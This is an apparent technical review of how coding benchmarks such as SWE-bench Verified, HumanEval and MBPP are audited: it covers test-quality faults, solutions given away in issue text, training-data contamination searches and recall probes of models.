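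### Finding overly strict tests automatically

Having several engineers review each task is expensive, which is one reason OpenAI looked closely at only part of each benchmark. Aggarwal and Hu tried using two language models instead, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. They gave both models each task's description and tests, but not the gold patch, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task only if both models answered no.

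To measure the error rate, they first ran the method on 206 tasks where human reviews and agents' results had already made it fairly clear whether the tests were too strict. The two models flagged 89% of the tasks known to have overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. Across the full benchmarks, they flagged 117 tasks in Verified (23%) and 258 in Pro (35%). The Verified count is higher than OpenAI's 82 partly because it covers all 500 tasks, including ones that most agents solve.

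The 30 best public submissions to Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the rest. Harder tasks were flagged more often, but difficulty does not explain the whole gap. Among tasks that reviewers expected to take a developer less than 15 minutes, the submissions solved 41% of the flagged ones and 93% of the others.

A low success rate still doesn't prove that the failed patches were correct. To test whether they were, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen only the unstated requirements in the flagged tests. They checked that the gold patch still passed and the unfixed code still failed. They then ran the looser tests on 2,186 patches that had failed the original ones, and 61% passed.

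Loosening any test lets more code through, so the researchers ran a control on tasks that neither model had flagged, making Claude relax one requirement in each. Of the patches that had failed the original tests, 29% then passed. The gap between 61% and 29% supports the flags, but the control also suggests that some of the 61% are wrong patches that the looser tests accepted.

The task pylint-4661 shows that a test can be too strict and its replacement too loose. The issue asks Pylint to stop storing data in its own folder in the user's home directory and to follow a standard that puts data in `~/.local/share/`. The hidden test requires the cache directory instead. All 30 submissions failed this test but passed a looser version. However, the looser version would also accept `/tmp/pylint`, a location that the issue gives no reason to use. Aggarwal and Hu therefore treat their corrected scores,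 which add 33 to 60 tasks to each submission, as upper limits.

*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) examines a more specific fault, the "specification-oracle gap", where passing the tests requires information that the description leaves out, such as the name of a constant, the path of a file or the exact wording of a message. In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether a program's output is right. Ding wrote a program that reads the tests without running them, lists every name, path and fixed value they depend on, and classifies each one. On examples held back for checking, 89.2% of the gaps the program reported were real, and it found 92.9% of the real ones.

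Ding applied this to SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 graded milestones and 35 published runs. In 25 milestones, at least one test depended on a name or path that the description didn't state and an agent couldn't infer. Build units (pieces of code compiled together) with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar units without one. When Ding removed a single hidden name from the reference solution, the tests no longer compiled in 126 of 128 cases. One missing name is therefore enough to fail a unit, although the units with hidden names may also have been harder in other ways.

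When Ding removed the affected tests, the ranking of the agents held up, but scores within individual repositories shifted. The affected tests had favoured agents that reproduce names from the original project. So a leaderboard can rank models roughly correctly and still mislead readers about what each one can do.

Aggarwal and Hu got a different result for Verified. If every patch that passed the looser tests counted as a success, 28 of the top 30 submissions would change rank, some by up to 10 places. But only 43 tasks separate the first submission from the thirtieth, so even a small correction reorders them. Rankings are probably most reliable where the gaps between models are large.

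Ding's results for four other benchmarks suggest that the fault depends on how a benchmark's makers prepare the tasks. Gaps affected a third or more of the tasks when the descriptions were release notes or summaries by a language model, but almost none when the makers had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests. Screening can still miss problems, since Aggarwal and Hu flagged 23% of Verified, which OpenAI's reviewers had screened in 2024. They counted missing names and paths, but also tasks where the tests accept only one of several reasonable behaviours.

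### Tests that accept wrong code

Researchers documented the opposite fault in HumanEval soon after the benchmark became popular. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, a system that uses a language model to write new test inputs and then makes many small changes to them to produce more. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, keeps the same 164 problems and adds about 764 tests to the original seven or eight for each, by the count in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026). The new tests caught a significant amount of wrong code that the old ones had passed.

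HumanEval's first problem is to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. Code that wrongly counts numbers exactly one threshold apart as closer still passes the original tests, but adding a test with a list of just 1.0 and 2.0 and a threshold of 1.0 would expose the mistake.

SWE-bench has the same weakness on a larger scale. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, noticed that the benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. They ran all of the developers' tests on the passing patches from three coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, and on average 7.8% of those patches failed.

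They then built a tool, PatchDiff, that uses a language model to write tests that give different results for the agent's patch and the gold patch. It found a difference for 29.6% of the passing patches. A different result isn't necessarily wrong, so the researchers checked 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. Overall, they estimate that weak tests raised the agents' scores by about six percentage points.

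In one case, SymPy raised the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted" when a user tried to create a point with ordinary coordinates while automatic evaluation was off. The gold patch corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the error but also let users create points with imaginary coordinates. The hidden tests didn't cover that case, so the patch passed even though the agent had missed the cause of the bug.

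Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) took a more aggressive approach in *SWE-ABS*, using GPT-5 to write tests for code that the existing tests missed. GPT-5 also wrote deliberately wrong fixes that still passed, and then tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on Verified, or about one in five. The leading agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. Scores on a sample of SWE-Bench Pro tasks fell by a similar amount, so a harder benchmark does not necessarily have better tests.

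Stronger tests can bring back the first fault. In the task django-10973, Django has to pass a database password to another program. The gold patch converts the password to text first, but 25 agent patches don't. All 25 passed the original test, which uses only a text password, and fail the new one, which uses a password that isn't text. The new test is fair only if a careful developer would expect such a password. Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests by hand and found that the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the gold patch. They corrected these tests before calculating the final scores.

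Errors from overly strict tests and errors from weak tests partly cancel out. According to Aggarwal and Hu, loosening strict tests would raise a typical top-30 submission's score by at most 9 percentage points, while in *SWE-ABS*, strengthening weak tests lowered scores by an average of 14.6 points. A leaderboard total may therefore be more accurate than the verdicts on individual tasks. Researchers studying memorisation still need accurate individual verdicts, because they usually have to compare groups of tasks and know which ones a model really solved.

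### Solutions in the issue text

Some tasks have good tests but reveal the solution. People who report bugs often know how to fix them, and some include the code. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue et al., 2024) examined 251 patches that GPT-4 produced with the SWE-agent harness and that passed all the tests in the original SWE-bench. For 82 of them (33%), the issue or the comments below it spelled out the solution. In sympy-16669, the report contained the exact code change. The proportion was the same among GPT-4's successes on Verified (37 of 112).

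These counts include solutions in comments, which help only if the harness shows the comments to the model. They also don't show how many of the tasks GPT-4 would have failed without the hint.

Copying a fix from the issue is not memorisation, because the fix is in the prompt. An evaluator who searches the training data may therefore find nothing suspicious. Using only recent tasks doesn't help either, since new bug reports can also include the fix. To detect this kind of copying, the evaluator has to compare the issue with the gold patch.

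A model that spots a good suggestion and applies it is useful to a maintainer who just wants the bug fixed. It makes sense to keep these tasks in a benchmark of practical usefulness, but report them separately when the score is meant to measure reasoning.

### How to audit a coding benchmark

These studies suggest a procedure that an evaluator can follow before running any test for memorisation:

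1. **List what the tests require.** This includes names, file paths, exact messages, return values and the order of results. Mark each requirement as stated in the task, settled by the existing code, or open. For each open one, try to describe a correct fix that would fail.
2. **Look at the repository.** A detail that seems arbitrary may follow from a convention in a nearby file. Aggarwal and Hu's judges couldn't see the code, and the researchers list this as a source of errors. OpenAI's agents could.
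3. **Try to get wrong code past the tests.** Run the developers' full test suite as well as the files from the pull request, and write some plausible but incorrect fixes. Check the scoring software too. *UTBoost* (2025) found errors in how SWE-bench read the results of its own tests.
4. **Compare the task description with the gold patch** to find solutions that the description gives away.
5. **Review passes as well as failures.** OpenAI's audit of Verified covered only tasks that o3 struggled with, which is a good way to find overly strict tests but a poor way to find weak ones.
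6. **Repair or remove the faulty tasks.** After a repair, check that the gold patch passes, that the unfixed code fails, and that known wrong fixes still fail. Then rerun the stored patches and report the scores before and after.

Language models can now do much of this work. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, describe an agent that checks individual tasks for missing information and weak grading. *BackendForge* (2026), a benchmark of web services, uses a review agent during test writing and rejects any test that the visible description doesn't support. Aggarwal and Hu spent $94 to judge every task in their study. People still need to check a sample, because an automated judge can make errors that only an independent review will reveal.

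A list of the tasks with overly strict tests remains useful even after those tasks are removed from the score. Aggarwal and Hu suggest asking models to supply the unstated details these tests require, first from the issue alone and then with the repository available. If a model can supply a detail only with the repository, it probably inferred it. If it gets a detail right from the issue alone, and the detail is unlikely to be guessed, that suggests recall.

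The public usually sees only a percentage. Ganhotra proposes a rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Alongside each score, the publisher would explain how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, list the unstated details that the tests require, and describe any steps to limit leaks. The publisher would also give a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. Ganhotra would apply the rule to companies' internal benchmarks as well. For example, OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on its internal Expert-SWE benchmark without disclosing the benchmark's contents or how it was checked.

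OpenAI's two audits don't meet this standard, because the company published the share of faulty tasks but didn't say which tasks they were. If it had, anyone with a model's task-by-task results could count how many of the 82 faulty Verified tasks the model passed. Instead, readers can only work out a minimum, such as 57 for Claude Fable 5.

If a list of unstated details is public, future models may train on it and learn exactly what the hidden tests require. One solution is to add the missing details to the task descriptions, and Ding has released such additions. Every model then gets the required name with the task, so remembering it from the original project is no longer an advantage.

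## Searching training data for benchmark problems

After auditing the tests, an evaluator can check whether the model's training data contained the benchmark's problems or solutions. The most direct way is to search the data, but most developers don't release it, so researchers have concentrated on the few models whose training data is public. Pythia (2023) was trained on The Pile, a general collection of text that includes code from GitHub, and StarCoder (2023) was trained on The Stack, a collection of openly licensed code. Olmo 3 (2025) has public data for both pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, and post-training, the shorter phase that teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems.

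### How to match code when the names have changed

MBPP is a benchmark of 974 short Python problems, similar in style to HumanEval. One problem asks for a function that reports whether all the numbers in a list are different. The reference solution, `test_distinct`, takes a list called `data` and returns true if `len(data) == len(set(data))` and false otherwise. Turning a list into a set removes repeats, so the lengths are equal only if there were none. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, found nearly the same function in The Stack. That function is named `is_simple`, its input is called `graph`, and it returns 1.0 or 0.0 instead of true or false.

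Exact matching, which looks for the whole solution character by character, misses this copy. So does n-gram overlap, which looks for a run of n consecutive words or tokens that appears in both texts. OpenAI used runs of 13 for GPT-3 and a shared stretch of 50 characters for GPT-4. If every name, number and symbol counts as one token, the longest run the two functions share is six tokens, `) == len(set(`. A filter set to six would catch the copy but would also flag other programs that compare a length with the length of a set.

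Edit distance is a less strict measure. It counts the character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. The two functions score 79 on a scale where 100 means identical.

A syntax tree represents a program by its structure, regardless of the names used. Here, the structure is a function with one input, a comparison between two lengths, and two return statements. Dolos, a tool for detecting plagiarism in students' code, compares programs by their syntax trees and gives the pair a score of 93.

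Comparing structure also causes errors. Dolos gave a perfect 100 to a pair in which one function counts numbers at least zero and the other counts numbers at most zero. It gave 0 to an exact copy of another MBPP solution because someone had commented out most of the copy, and comments are not part of a program's structure. Edit distance scored that copy 91.

Embeddings can find matches that differ even in structure. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This works for problem descriptions as well as code, but someone has to decide how similar two lists must be to count as a match. Newer searches therefore use embeddings to find candidates and then a language model to check each one.

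### How much of each benchmark the searches found

For each problem, Riddell and colleagues slid a window the length of the reference solution, one character at a time, across the GitHub part of The Pile and 60 GB of Python from The Stack, and kept the 500 passages closest by edit distance. They then used Dolos to compare syntax trees and took the higher of the two similarity scores for each passage. They counted a problem as seen if its best match scored 100. By this standard, The Pile contained solutions to 12.2% of HumanEval and 3.6% of MBPP, and The Stack contained 18.9% and 20.8%, although its makers had already tried to remove both benchmarks by string matching.

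Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025), in *LessLeak-Bench*, searched StarCoder's training data for problems from 83 software benchmarks and found far less overlap. They used MinHash, a fast method of estimating how many short token sequences two documents share, and then had two people label each candidate pair. They confirmed that 3 of HumanEval's 164 problems (1.8%) and 4 of MBPP's 974 (0.4%) were in the training data.

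StarCoder's data comes from The Stack, so the search method probably explains most of the difference. MinHash compared each benchmark problem with a whole file, and a short function makes up little of a long file's text. Riddell and colleagues compared passages of equal length but didn't remove false matches from their counts.

The same study found near-duplicates of 53 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (10.6%) and attributes them to GitHub issues in the training data. This probably understates how much of the benchmark StarCoder was trained on. Once a project merges a fix, every later copy of the repository contains the corrected lines, but they are scattered through long files that don't resemble the benchmark's entry for the task. Leakage was worst for QuixBugs, a set of 40 small programs with bugs. All 40 had leaked because the training data included a copy of the benchmark's repository.

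Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used a much broader definition of a match when they searched Olmo 3's training data for *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They computed embeddings for about 260 GB of text, comprising all the post-training data and a random 1% of the pre-training data. They then used a language model to check 100 close matches per problem from each of five datasets for "semantic duplicates", which are training examples that pose the same task, pose a more general version of it, or supply the idea needed to solve it. They found at least one for every MBPP problem they checked and for 76% of the problems in a test set from Codeforces, the programming competition site.

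| Search | Data | What counts as a match | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riddell and colleagues | 60 GB of The Stack | Passage with a perfect score on text or structure | 18.9% | 20.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues | StarCoder's Python files | Near-duplicate confirmed by people | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Spiesberger and colleagues | Post-training data and 1% of pre-training data for Olmo 3 | Same task, more general task or key idea | Not searched | 100% |

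One MBPP problem, for example, is to flatten a nested list, turning a list that contains other lists into a single plain one. The reference solution explicitly tracks unfinished lists, while the matching function in Olmo 3's data calls itself on each inner list. A match this loose shows that the problem wasn't new to the model, but not that the model memorised a particular solution.

### Rephrased problems and synthetic data

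Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, tested whether training on rewritten benchmark problems can raise a score undetected. They had a language model rewrite the HumanEval problems with different names, coding styles and implementations, then trained CodeLlama, an open model from Meta, on the rewritten problems. The 13-billion-parameter version's score on the original benchmark rose from 36.0% to 81.1%, when GPT-4 scored 67.0%. Training on solutions translated into C raised the score only to 48.2%, while a mixture of five other languages raised it to 67.1%.

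They also tested several filters on 100 rewritten pairs and 100 unrelated ones. A filter that looked for shared runs of ten tokens caught none of the rewritten Python problems. A filter based on embeddings did well on Python but worse on the C translations. Adding a language model's judgment after the embeddings step left almost no mistakes in either language.

CodeLlama trained only on the rewritten test, so its score of 81.1% shows how much such copies can raise a score, not how much they usually do. But ordinary training data does contain similar copies. Yang and colleagues found rephrased versions of 21 HumanEval problems (12.8%) in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 exercises written by an OpenAI model. One HumanEval problem asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n, and its reference solution is a single call to Python's `sum`. The CodeAlpaca version asks for the same thing but adds the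 numbers in a loop. The OpenAI model may have learned the problem from a copy of HumanEval, or just written a common beginner's exercise.

Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024), in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, describe three ways a benchmark can influence a model, the first of which is direct copying into its training data. They searched public GitHub repositories for each HumanEval prompt and found at least 43 hits per prompt, with a median of 99. Developers who train on customer usage logs can also pick up benchmark problems that outsiders submitted while testing an earlier version of the model.

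The second is synthetic data like CodeAlpaca. There are only so many short, self-contained programming exercises, so a large enough set may cover most of the problems in HumanEval. When a set of about 110,000 such exercises, called Evol-Instruct, was added to the training of one of Cohere's models, its HumanEval score rose by 9% and its MBPP score by 2%. Its score on LBPP, a set of 161 newly commissioned problems, stayed the same. This is consistent with the exercises overlapping with the older benchmarks. But the LBPP problems were chosen because a strong model couldn't solve them, so the exercises may have been too easy to help.

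The third is model selection, which searching the training data can't detect. A developer who trains several versions of a model and releases the one with the best HumanEval score has fitted the model to the benchmark, even if no benchmark problem entered the training data.

### Why a gap between seen and unseen problems can mislead

Once a search has sorted a benchmark into seen and unseen problems, researchers can compare the model's accuracy on the two groups. The largest StarCoderBase model solved 71.2% of the MBPP problems that Riddell and colleagues classed as seen and 33.8% of the others. On HumanEval, it solved 64.5% of the seen problems and 22.6% of the others.

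These gaps are not yet the effect of exposure, because solutions to easy problems may be more common online. The gap has two parts:

$$A_{\text{seen}}-A_{\text{unseen}}=\underbrace{(A_{\text{seen}}-A^{*}_{\text{seen}})}_{\text{exposure}}+\underbrace{(A^{*}_{\text{seen}}-A_{\text{unseen}})}_{\text{difficulty}}$$

Here A is the model's accuracy on each group, and A* is the accuracy it would have had on the seen problems if they had not been in its training data. Nobody can observe A* directly, but another model can provide a rough check on difficulty.

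To test whether the MBPP problems StarCoderBase had seen were simply easier, Riddell and colleagues used CodeGen-NL, which was trained on The Pile. Of the 104 MBPP problems they had found in The Stack, StarCoderBase's training data, only two were also in The Pile. CodeGen-NL solved 11.5% of the 104, compared with 19.6% of MBPP as a whole, which works out at about 21.7% of the remaining problems. The 104 problems were therefore, if anything, harder for CodeGen-NL than the rest. Difficulty is unlikely to explain StarCoderBase's 37-point gap on MBPP, although CodeGen-NL was a much weaker model and different problems may have been hard for it.

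The same check doesn't work for HumanEval. Sixteen of the 20 problems found in The Pile were also in The Stack, so CodeGen-NL had seen many of the same solutions. The overlap may also mean that these solutions are standard enough to appear in any large collection of code.

Zhou and colleagues reported that the 7-billion-parameter StarCoder did 4.9 times better on leaked problems from APPS, a set of 10,000 programming exercises, solving 4.4% of them and 0.9% of the rest. They did not check whether the two groups were equally difficult. The groups could easily differ, because APPS ranges from introductory exercises to competition problems. They also found only 108 leaked problems in all of APPS, so 4.4% is at most about five problems.

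A solution can also appear in the training data without helping the model solve the problem. One MBPP problem is to find the closest smaller number than n, and the answer is n − 1. StarCoderBase's training data contained similar code at least ten times, but the model still got the problem wrong, perhaps because nothing in the data connected that code with the description.

### Training on some test problems and not others

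Researchers can estimate the effect of exposure more cleanly by choosing which problems go into the training data. If they choose at random, the included and excluded problems should be about equally difficult, and any large difference in the model's scores on them is probably due to the training. *Dynamic Benchmarking of Reasoning Capabilities in Code Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simple version of this experiment, in which models were trained on increasing shares of HumanEval or MBPP. Their pass@1 rose steadily on the leaked benchmark and changed little on others.

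Spiesberger and colleagues split MBPP problems into two halves of about 210 and trained Olmo 3 on one half. In one run they used exact copies of the problems, and in another they used rewritten versions. Both came with worked answers from Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested each model on the original problems from both halves, and on HumanEval:

| Training | Half used in training | Other half | HumanEval |
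|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | Not reported separately | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Rewritten versions | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

When the training data contained exact copies, the model scored 14 points higher on the half it had trained on, a gap about three times its standard error. Accuracy on the other half barely changed, so the gap is a fairly direct estimate of how much exposure raised accuracy in this experiment.

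By contrast, training on the rewritten versions raised accuracy on both halves, and the gap between them was only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. An evaluator who compared only seen and unseen problems would therefore conclude that the training had made no difference. Some of the improvement may be real learning, since the HumanEval score also rose by almost 12 points, but HumanEval is so similar to MBPP that this is weak evidence of improvement at other kinds of programming. Olmo 3's earlier training data also contained semantic duplicates of every MBPP problem, so neither half was completely new to it.

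*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) controlled for difficulty by testing every task both with and without exposure. Each of the 2,048 tasks, half in Python and half in SQL, left out one value and offered four options for it. The correct option depended on an arbitrary fact that a model could know only from training. For each of two models and each language, Singh trained two adapters (small sets of extra weights added to a fixed model), one on the facts for half the tasks and the other on the facts for the rest.

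The models scored about 25% without the relevant fact, which is what guessing would give. Having the fact raised their scores by only 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, even though the training data repeated each record 32 times. Paraphrasing the tasks hardly changed the effect, so rewording a leaked problem may not remove the advantage of having seen it.

Nobody could work out the answers, so all of this improvement came from memorised information. On an ordinary benchmark, a model can solve some problems without having seen them, and exposure can't improve its score on those. The gain of 3 to 11 points is evidence that exposure can raise a score, but subtracting it from a HumanEval result wouldn't correct for exposure.

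It also matters whether a solution appears in the training data with its problem description. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, trained small models from scratch on Java and Python code and added test inputs, test answers or both. Matched pairs of inputs and answers clearly raised the scores of a 150-million-parameter GPT-2 when it was tested straight after pre-training, but extensive further training on the task tended to erase the advantage. In larger models with public training data, only matched pairs made a difference. Finding a solution without its problem description, as in the n − 1 example, is therefore weaker evidence that a score is inflated. The study measured how closely answers resembled the reference text, not whether the code passed tests, so the size of the effect on pass@k is unknown.

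### Canary strings and closed models

Benchmark authors can make leaks easier to find by adding a canary string, a unique sequence of random characters, to every file they publish. Developers can then remove any document containing the string from their data before training. Outsiders can check whether a finished model can complete the string. If the string has 32 random hexadecimal digits, there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities, so a correct completion won't be a lucky guess.

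A canary string only works on copies that still include it. Someone who posts a few HumanEval solutions in a practice repository has no reason to copy the canary, and a model that generates synthetic exercises will normally leave it out. A canary also can't protect SWE-bench's gold patches, which were public before the benchmark was built. If a model can reproduce the string, its training data contained the string, though possibly from a web page about canaries. A model that can't reproduce it may still have trained on copies of the problems without the canary.

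For a closed model, outsiders usually have to rely on the developer's account of its own search. Yang and colleagues report, for example, that OpenAI found that 25% of HumanEval had contaminated GPT-4's training data. But a developer can filter its data as described and still miss most of the duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced several developers' filters from their descriptions and ran them on the semantic duplicates from Olmo 3's data. OpenAI's 50-character rule for GPT-4 removed 6.5% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones. Anthropic's filter for Claude Opus 4.5 removed 0.8% and 0.04%, respectively. These filters target copied text, so they were unlikely to catch a different program for the same task.

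Filters can miss exact copies too. In Olmo 3's post-training data, the same researchers found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test set for ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles on which Olmo's developers had reported scores. The developers have since fixed the error. Outsiders could find the copies by searching only because the developers, unlike most of their competitors, had made the data public.

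Researchers without access to the training data have to look for signs of exposure in the model's behaviour. Text should be more predictable to a model that has trained on it, but when Zhou and colleagues used this to classify an equal mix of leaked and clean samples, they were right only 40% to 50% of the time. Keung and Yu (2026), in *Keep Evaluation Fair*, report better results from a method that also checks whether the model's code works and how similar it is to known solutions. Exposure is easy to detect when a model reproduces the test itself, as ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did with 96% of HumanEval in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026). The paper recommends that developers routinely publish decontamination reports. A useful report would name the matching method, the cutoff and the stages of training that the developer searched, but outsiders would still need the data to confirm it.

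## Testing what a model recalls about a benchmark

When a developer keeps its training data closed, an evaluator can still test what the model recalls. One way is to withhold something needed to solve the problem, such as the code. If the model still gives the right answer, and nobody could have worked it out from the rest of the prompt, the model must have memorised it. The second condition is harder to meet, because people who know a popular project can guess a lot about it.

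In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) tested recall in three ways. They asked models to name the file that needs fixing, to rewrite functions removed from that file, and to continue the code from the point where the gold patch begins. They ran the first test on ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the other two on eight. The newest models were o3 and Claude 4 Opus, both from spring 2025.

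### Naming the faulty file from the issue alone

In the first probe, the prompt contains the repository's name and the issue text, but no code or list of files. The model must give one file path, which counts as correct if it exactly matches a file that the gold patch changes. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 was right 76% of the time.

A model could name the file that needs fixing without remembering the task, because file paths in a well-organised project follow conventions. In django-11099, for example, the reported bug is that `UsernameValidator` accepts usernames ending in a line break, and the fix is in `django/contrib/auth/validators.py`. A developer who knows that Django keeps its login code in `contrib/auth` could guess that path without having seen the bug. Some issues include part of the path. In a scikit-learn task that Liang and colleagues print, the user's sample code imports `linear_model`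 from `sklearn`, which reveals the folder.

The researchers therefore needed other tasks that were about as easy to guess but less likely to be in the training data. They collected 200 tasks from the original SWE-bench that are not in Verified, 217 mostly newer issues from the same repositories, and 245 tasks from seven other popular Python projects, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch. They also calculated a filtered accuracy, which leaves out every task whose issue contains a file path or an import statement. The filter removed 27% of Verified and similar shares of the newer issues and the tasks from other projects.

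| Model | Tasks counted | Verified | Rest of SWE-bench | Newer issues, same projects | Other popular projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | All | 76% | 69% | 59% | 55% |
| o3 | Filtered | 70% | 63% | 50% | 47% |
| Claude 4 Opus | All | 73% | 71% | 56% | 56% |
| Claude 4 Opus | Filtered | 66% | 65% | 47% | 42% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | All | 62% | 66% | 47% | 50% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Filtered | 51% | 58% | 35% | 38% |

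All ten models did worse on the newer issues than on Verified, by 14 to 22 points before filtering. Paths quoted in the issues don't explain these gaps, since o3's drop was 17 points before filtering and 20 points after it.

Liang and colleagues infer two kinds of memorisation from these results. They attribute the drop between Verified and other tasks in the same projects to memory of particular tasks, and the drop on outside projects to familiarity with the 12 SWE-bench repositories. The evidence that models remember particular tasks is mixed. After filtering, four of the ten models did no better on Verified than on the rest of SWE-bench. The other six may have done better on Verified because OpenAI's reviewers had removed tasks with vague issues, which makes the right file easier to guess.

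Comparing the newer issues with the rest of SWE-bench is a fairer test of memory for particular tasks, because OpenAI's reviewers had not selected either set for clarity. On the newer issues, o3 scores 10 points lower, or 13 after filtering. With about 200 tasks in each set, that is a little over two standard errors. The true effect of exposure could be larger, because the newer issues mostly postdate SWE-bench but not necessarily the models' training cutoffs, so the models may have seen some of those fixes too.

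A different mix of projects could produce part of the drop. Suppose a model that remembers none of the tasks can guess the right path for 85% of Django issues and 60% of others. It would score 71.5% on Verified, where 46% of the issues come from Django, but only about 64% on a set where 15% do. Comparing old and new issues within each project would remove this problem.

Differences between projects also complicate the outside comparisons. In tests by Liang and colleagues, o3 scored 30% on 75 C# tasks and 43% on 39 refactoring tasks, which ask for code to be reorganised without changing what it does. The C# repositories are about as large as those in Verified and have slightly longer issues, but the refactoring instructions average 15 tokens, compared with 451 for Verified issues. The researchers don't report repository sizes or issue lengths for the seven outside Python projects, so more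 files or less informative issues could explain some of the 21-point gap for o3.

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, added a useful control. They ran a similar probe twice, once with the issue alone and once with a list of all the repository's files. They also counted separately how often a model named at least one of the right files and how often it named all of them. The comparison tasks came from BeetleBox, a collection of bugs from many projects, and from SWE-rebench, which regularly adds new issues. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were:

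| Tasks | At least one file, issue only | All files, issue only | At least one file, with file list | All files, with file list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 72.8% | 65.0% | 83.6% | 76.0% |
| BeetleBox | 43.0% | 12.2% | 68.6% | 21.0% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 34.9% | 17.4% | 87.2% | 43.1% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues emphasise the columns for naming all the changed files, where scores on Verified are several times higher. But when a fix changes only one file, naming one file is the same as naming them all. Scores on BeetleBox drop sharply from the one-file measure to the all-files measure, which suggests that many of its fixes change several files. The paper doesn't adjust for this.

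With the file list, Claude found at least one relevant file slightly more often for the January SWE-rebench issues than for Verified, so those issues contained enough information to find one. Without the list, it did so less than half as often for the January issues as for Verified. Its advantage on Verified therefore seems to come largely from knowing which files exist in projects like Django. A model could know this without ever having seen the benchmark or the fix, and the knowledge is of little use to a coding agent, which can list the files itself.

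### Rewriting the functions that the fix changed

The second probe by Liang and colleagues tests recall of the solution more directly. They cut every function that the gold patch changes out of the faulty file, then gave each model the issue and the remaining code and asked it to write the missing functions. The paper describes the model as having no access to the function's specification or signature (its name and inputs), but the prompt does include the name.

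To measure copying, the researchers used 5-gram overlap. A 5-gram is a run of five consecutive tokens, and the measure is

$$\text{5-gram overlap}=\frac{\text{generated 5-grams that also occur in the reference}}{\text{all generated 5-grams}}$$

If the same 5-gram appears several times in the model's code, it counts only as many times as it appears in the reference.

The gold patch for django-11451 adds the line `if username is None or password is None:`. If each word and the colon count as one token, the line has nine tokens and therefore five 5-grams. If a model writes `if username is None or not password:` instead, its line has eight tokens and four 5-grams. Only the first of these, `if username is None or`, is in the reference, so the overlap is 25%. If the model writes `if password is None or username is None:`, the overlap is zero, although this line does the same thing as the original.

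Claude 4 Opus had the highest overlap with the reference, at 34.9% on Verified. Its overlap was 28.7% on the rest of SWE-bench, 18.2% on the newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on the outside projects. File names can't explain why its overlap was about twice as high on Verified as on the newer issues, although differences in the length and style of the functions might explain part of it.

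The pattern was weaker in other models. GPT-4.1 had an overlap of 8.3% on Verified and 11.5% on the C# tasks. o3-mini had an overlap of only 3.6% on Verified, yet it had named the right file in 68% of those tasks. A model can evidently name the right file without being able to reproduce the code, so a high score on the first probe is weak evidence that it memorised the patch.

High overlap doesn't necessarily mean that a model remembers the fix, either. A gold patch often changes a line or two of a long function, and the rest was in the public repository for years beforehand. A model that has memorised the old, faulty function will score well on this probe. To separate the two, Liang and colleagues subtracted the overlap with the faulty version from the overlap with the fixed one:

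$$\Delta_5=\text{overlap}(\text{output},\text{fixed})-\text{overlap}(\text{output},\text{faulty})$$

On Verified, the Claude models' output was closer to the fixed version than to the faulty one by roughly 3 to 6 percentage points. On the newer issues, six of the eight models produced code closer to the faulty version. This is consistent with the models having seen the older fixes but not the newer ones. But a model could also get closer to the fixed version by working out the fix from the issue's description, and the Claude models' output was closer to the fixed version on the outside projects too. Most of the 34.9% overlap is therefore evidence that Claude 4 Opus knew the repository's code, and only a few points bear on whether it knew the patch.

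Text overlap can give both false negatives and false positives, as Meeus and colleagues found when they ran the code that models had reproduced from training. In their tests of Olmo 3, comparing the text missed 92.2% of the functions that behaved like the original. Of the functions it flagged, 66.9% behaved differently, often because the shared text was boilerplate or comments. A low overlap score therefore doesn't rule out memorisation.

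### Continuing the code from just before the fix

The third probe gives the model the lines immediately before a change in the gold patch and asks it to continue. The prompt doesn't describe the bug. Liang and colleagues counted a task as compromised if the model reproduced at least one block of changed lines exactly. The share of Verified tasks compromised ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus.

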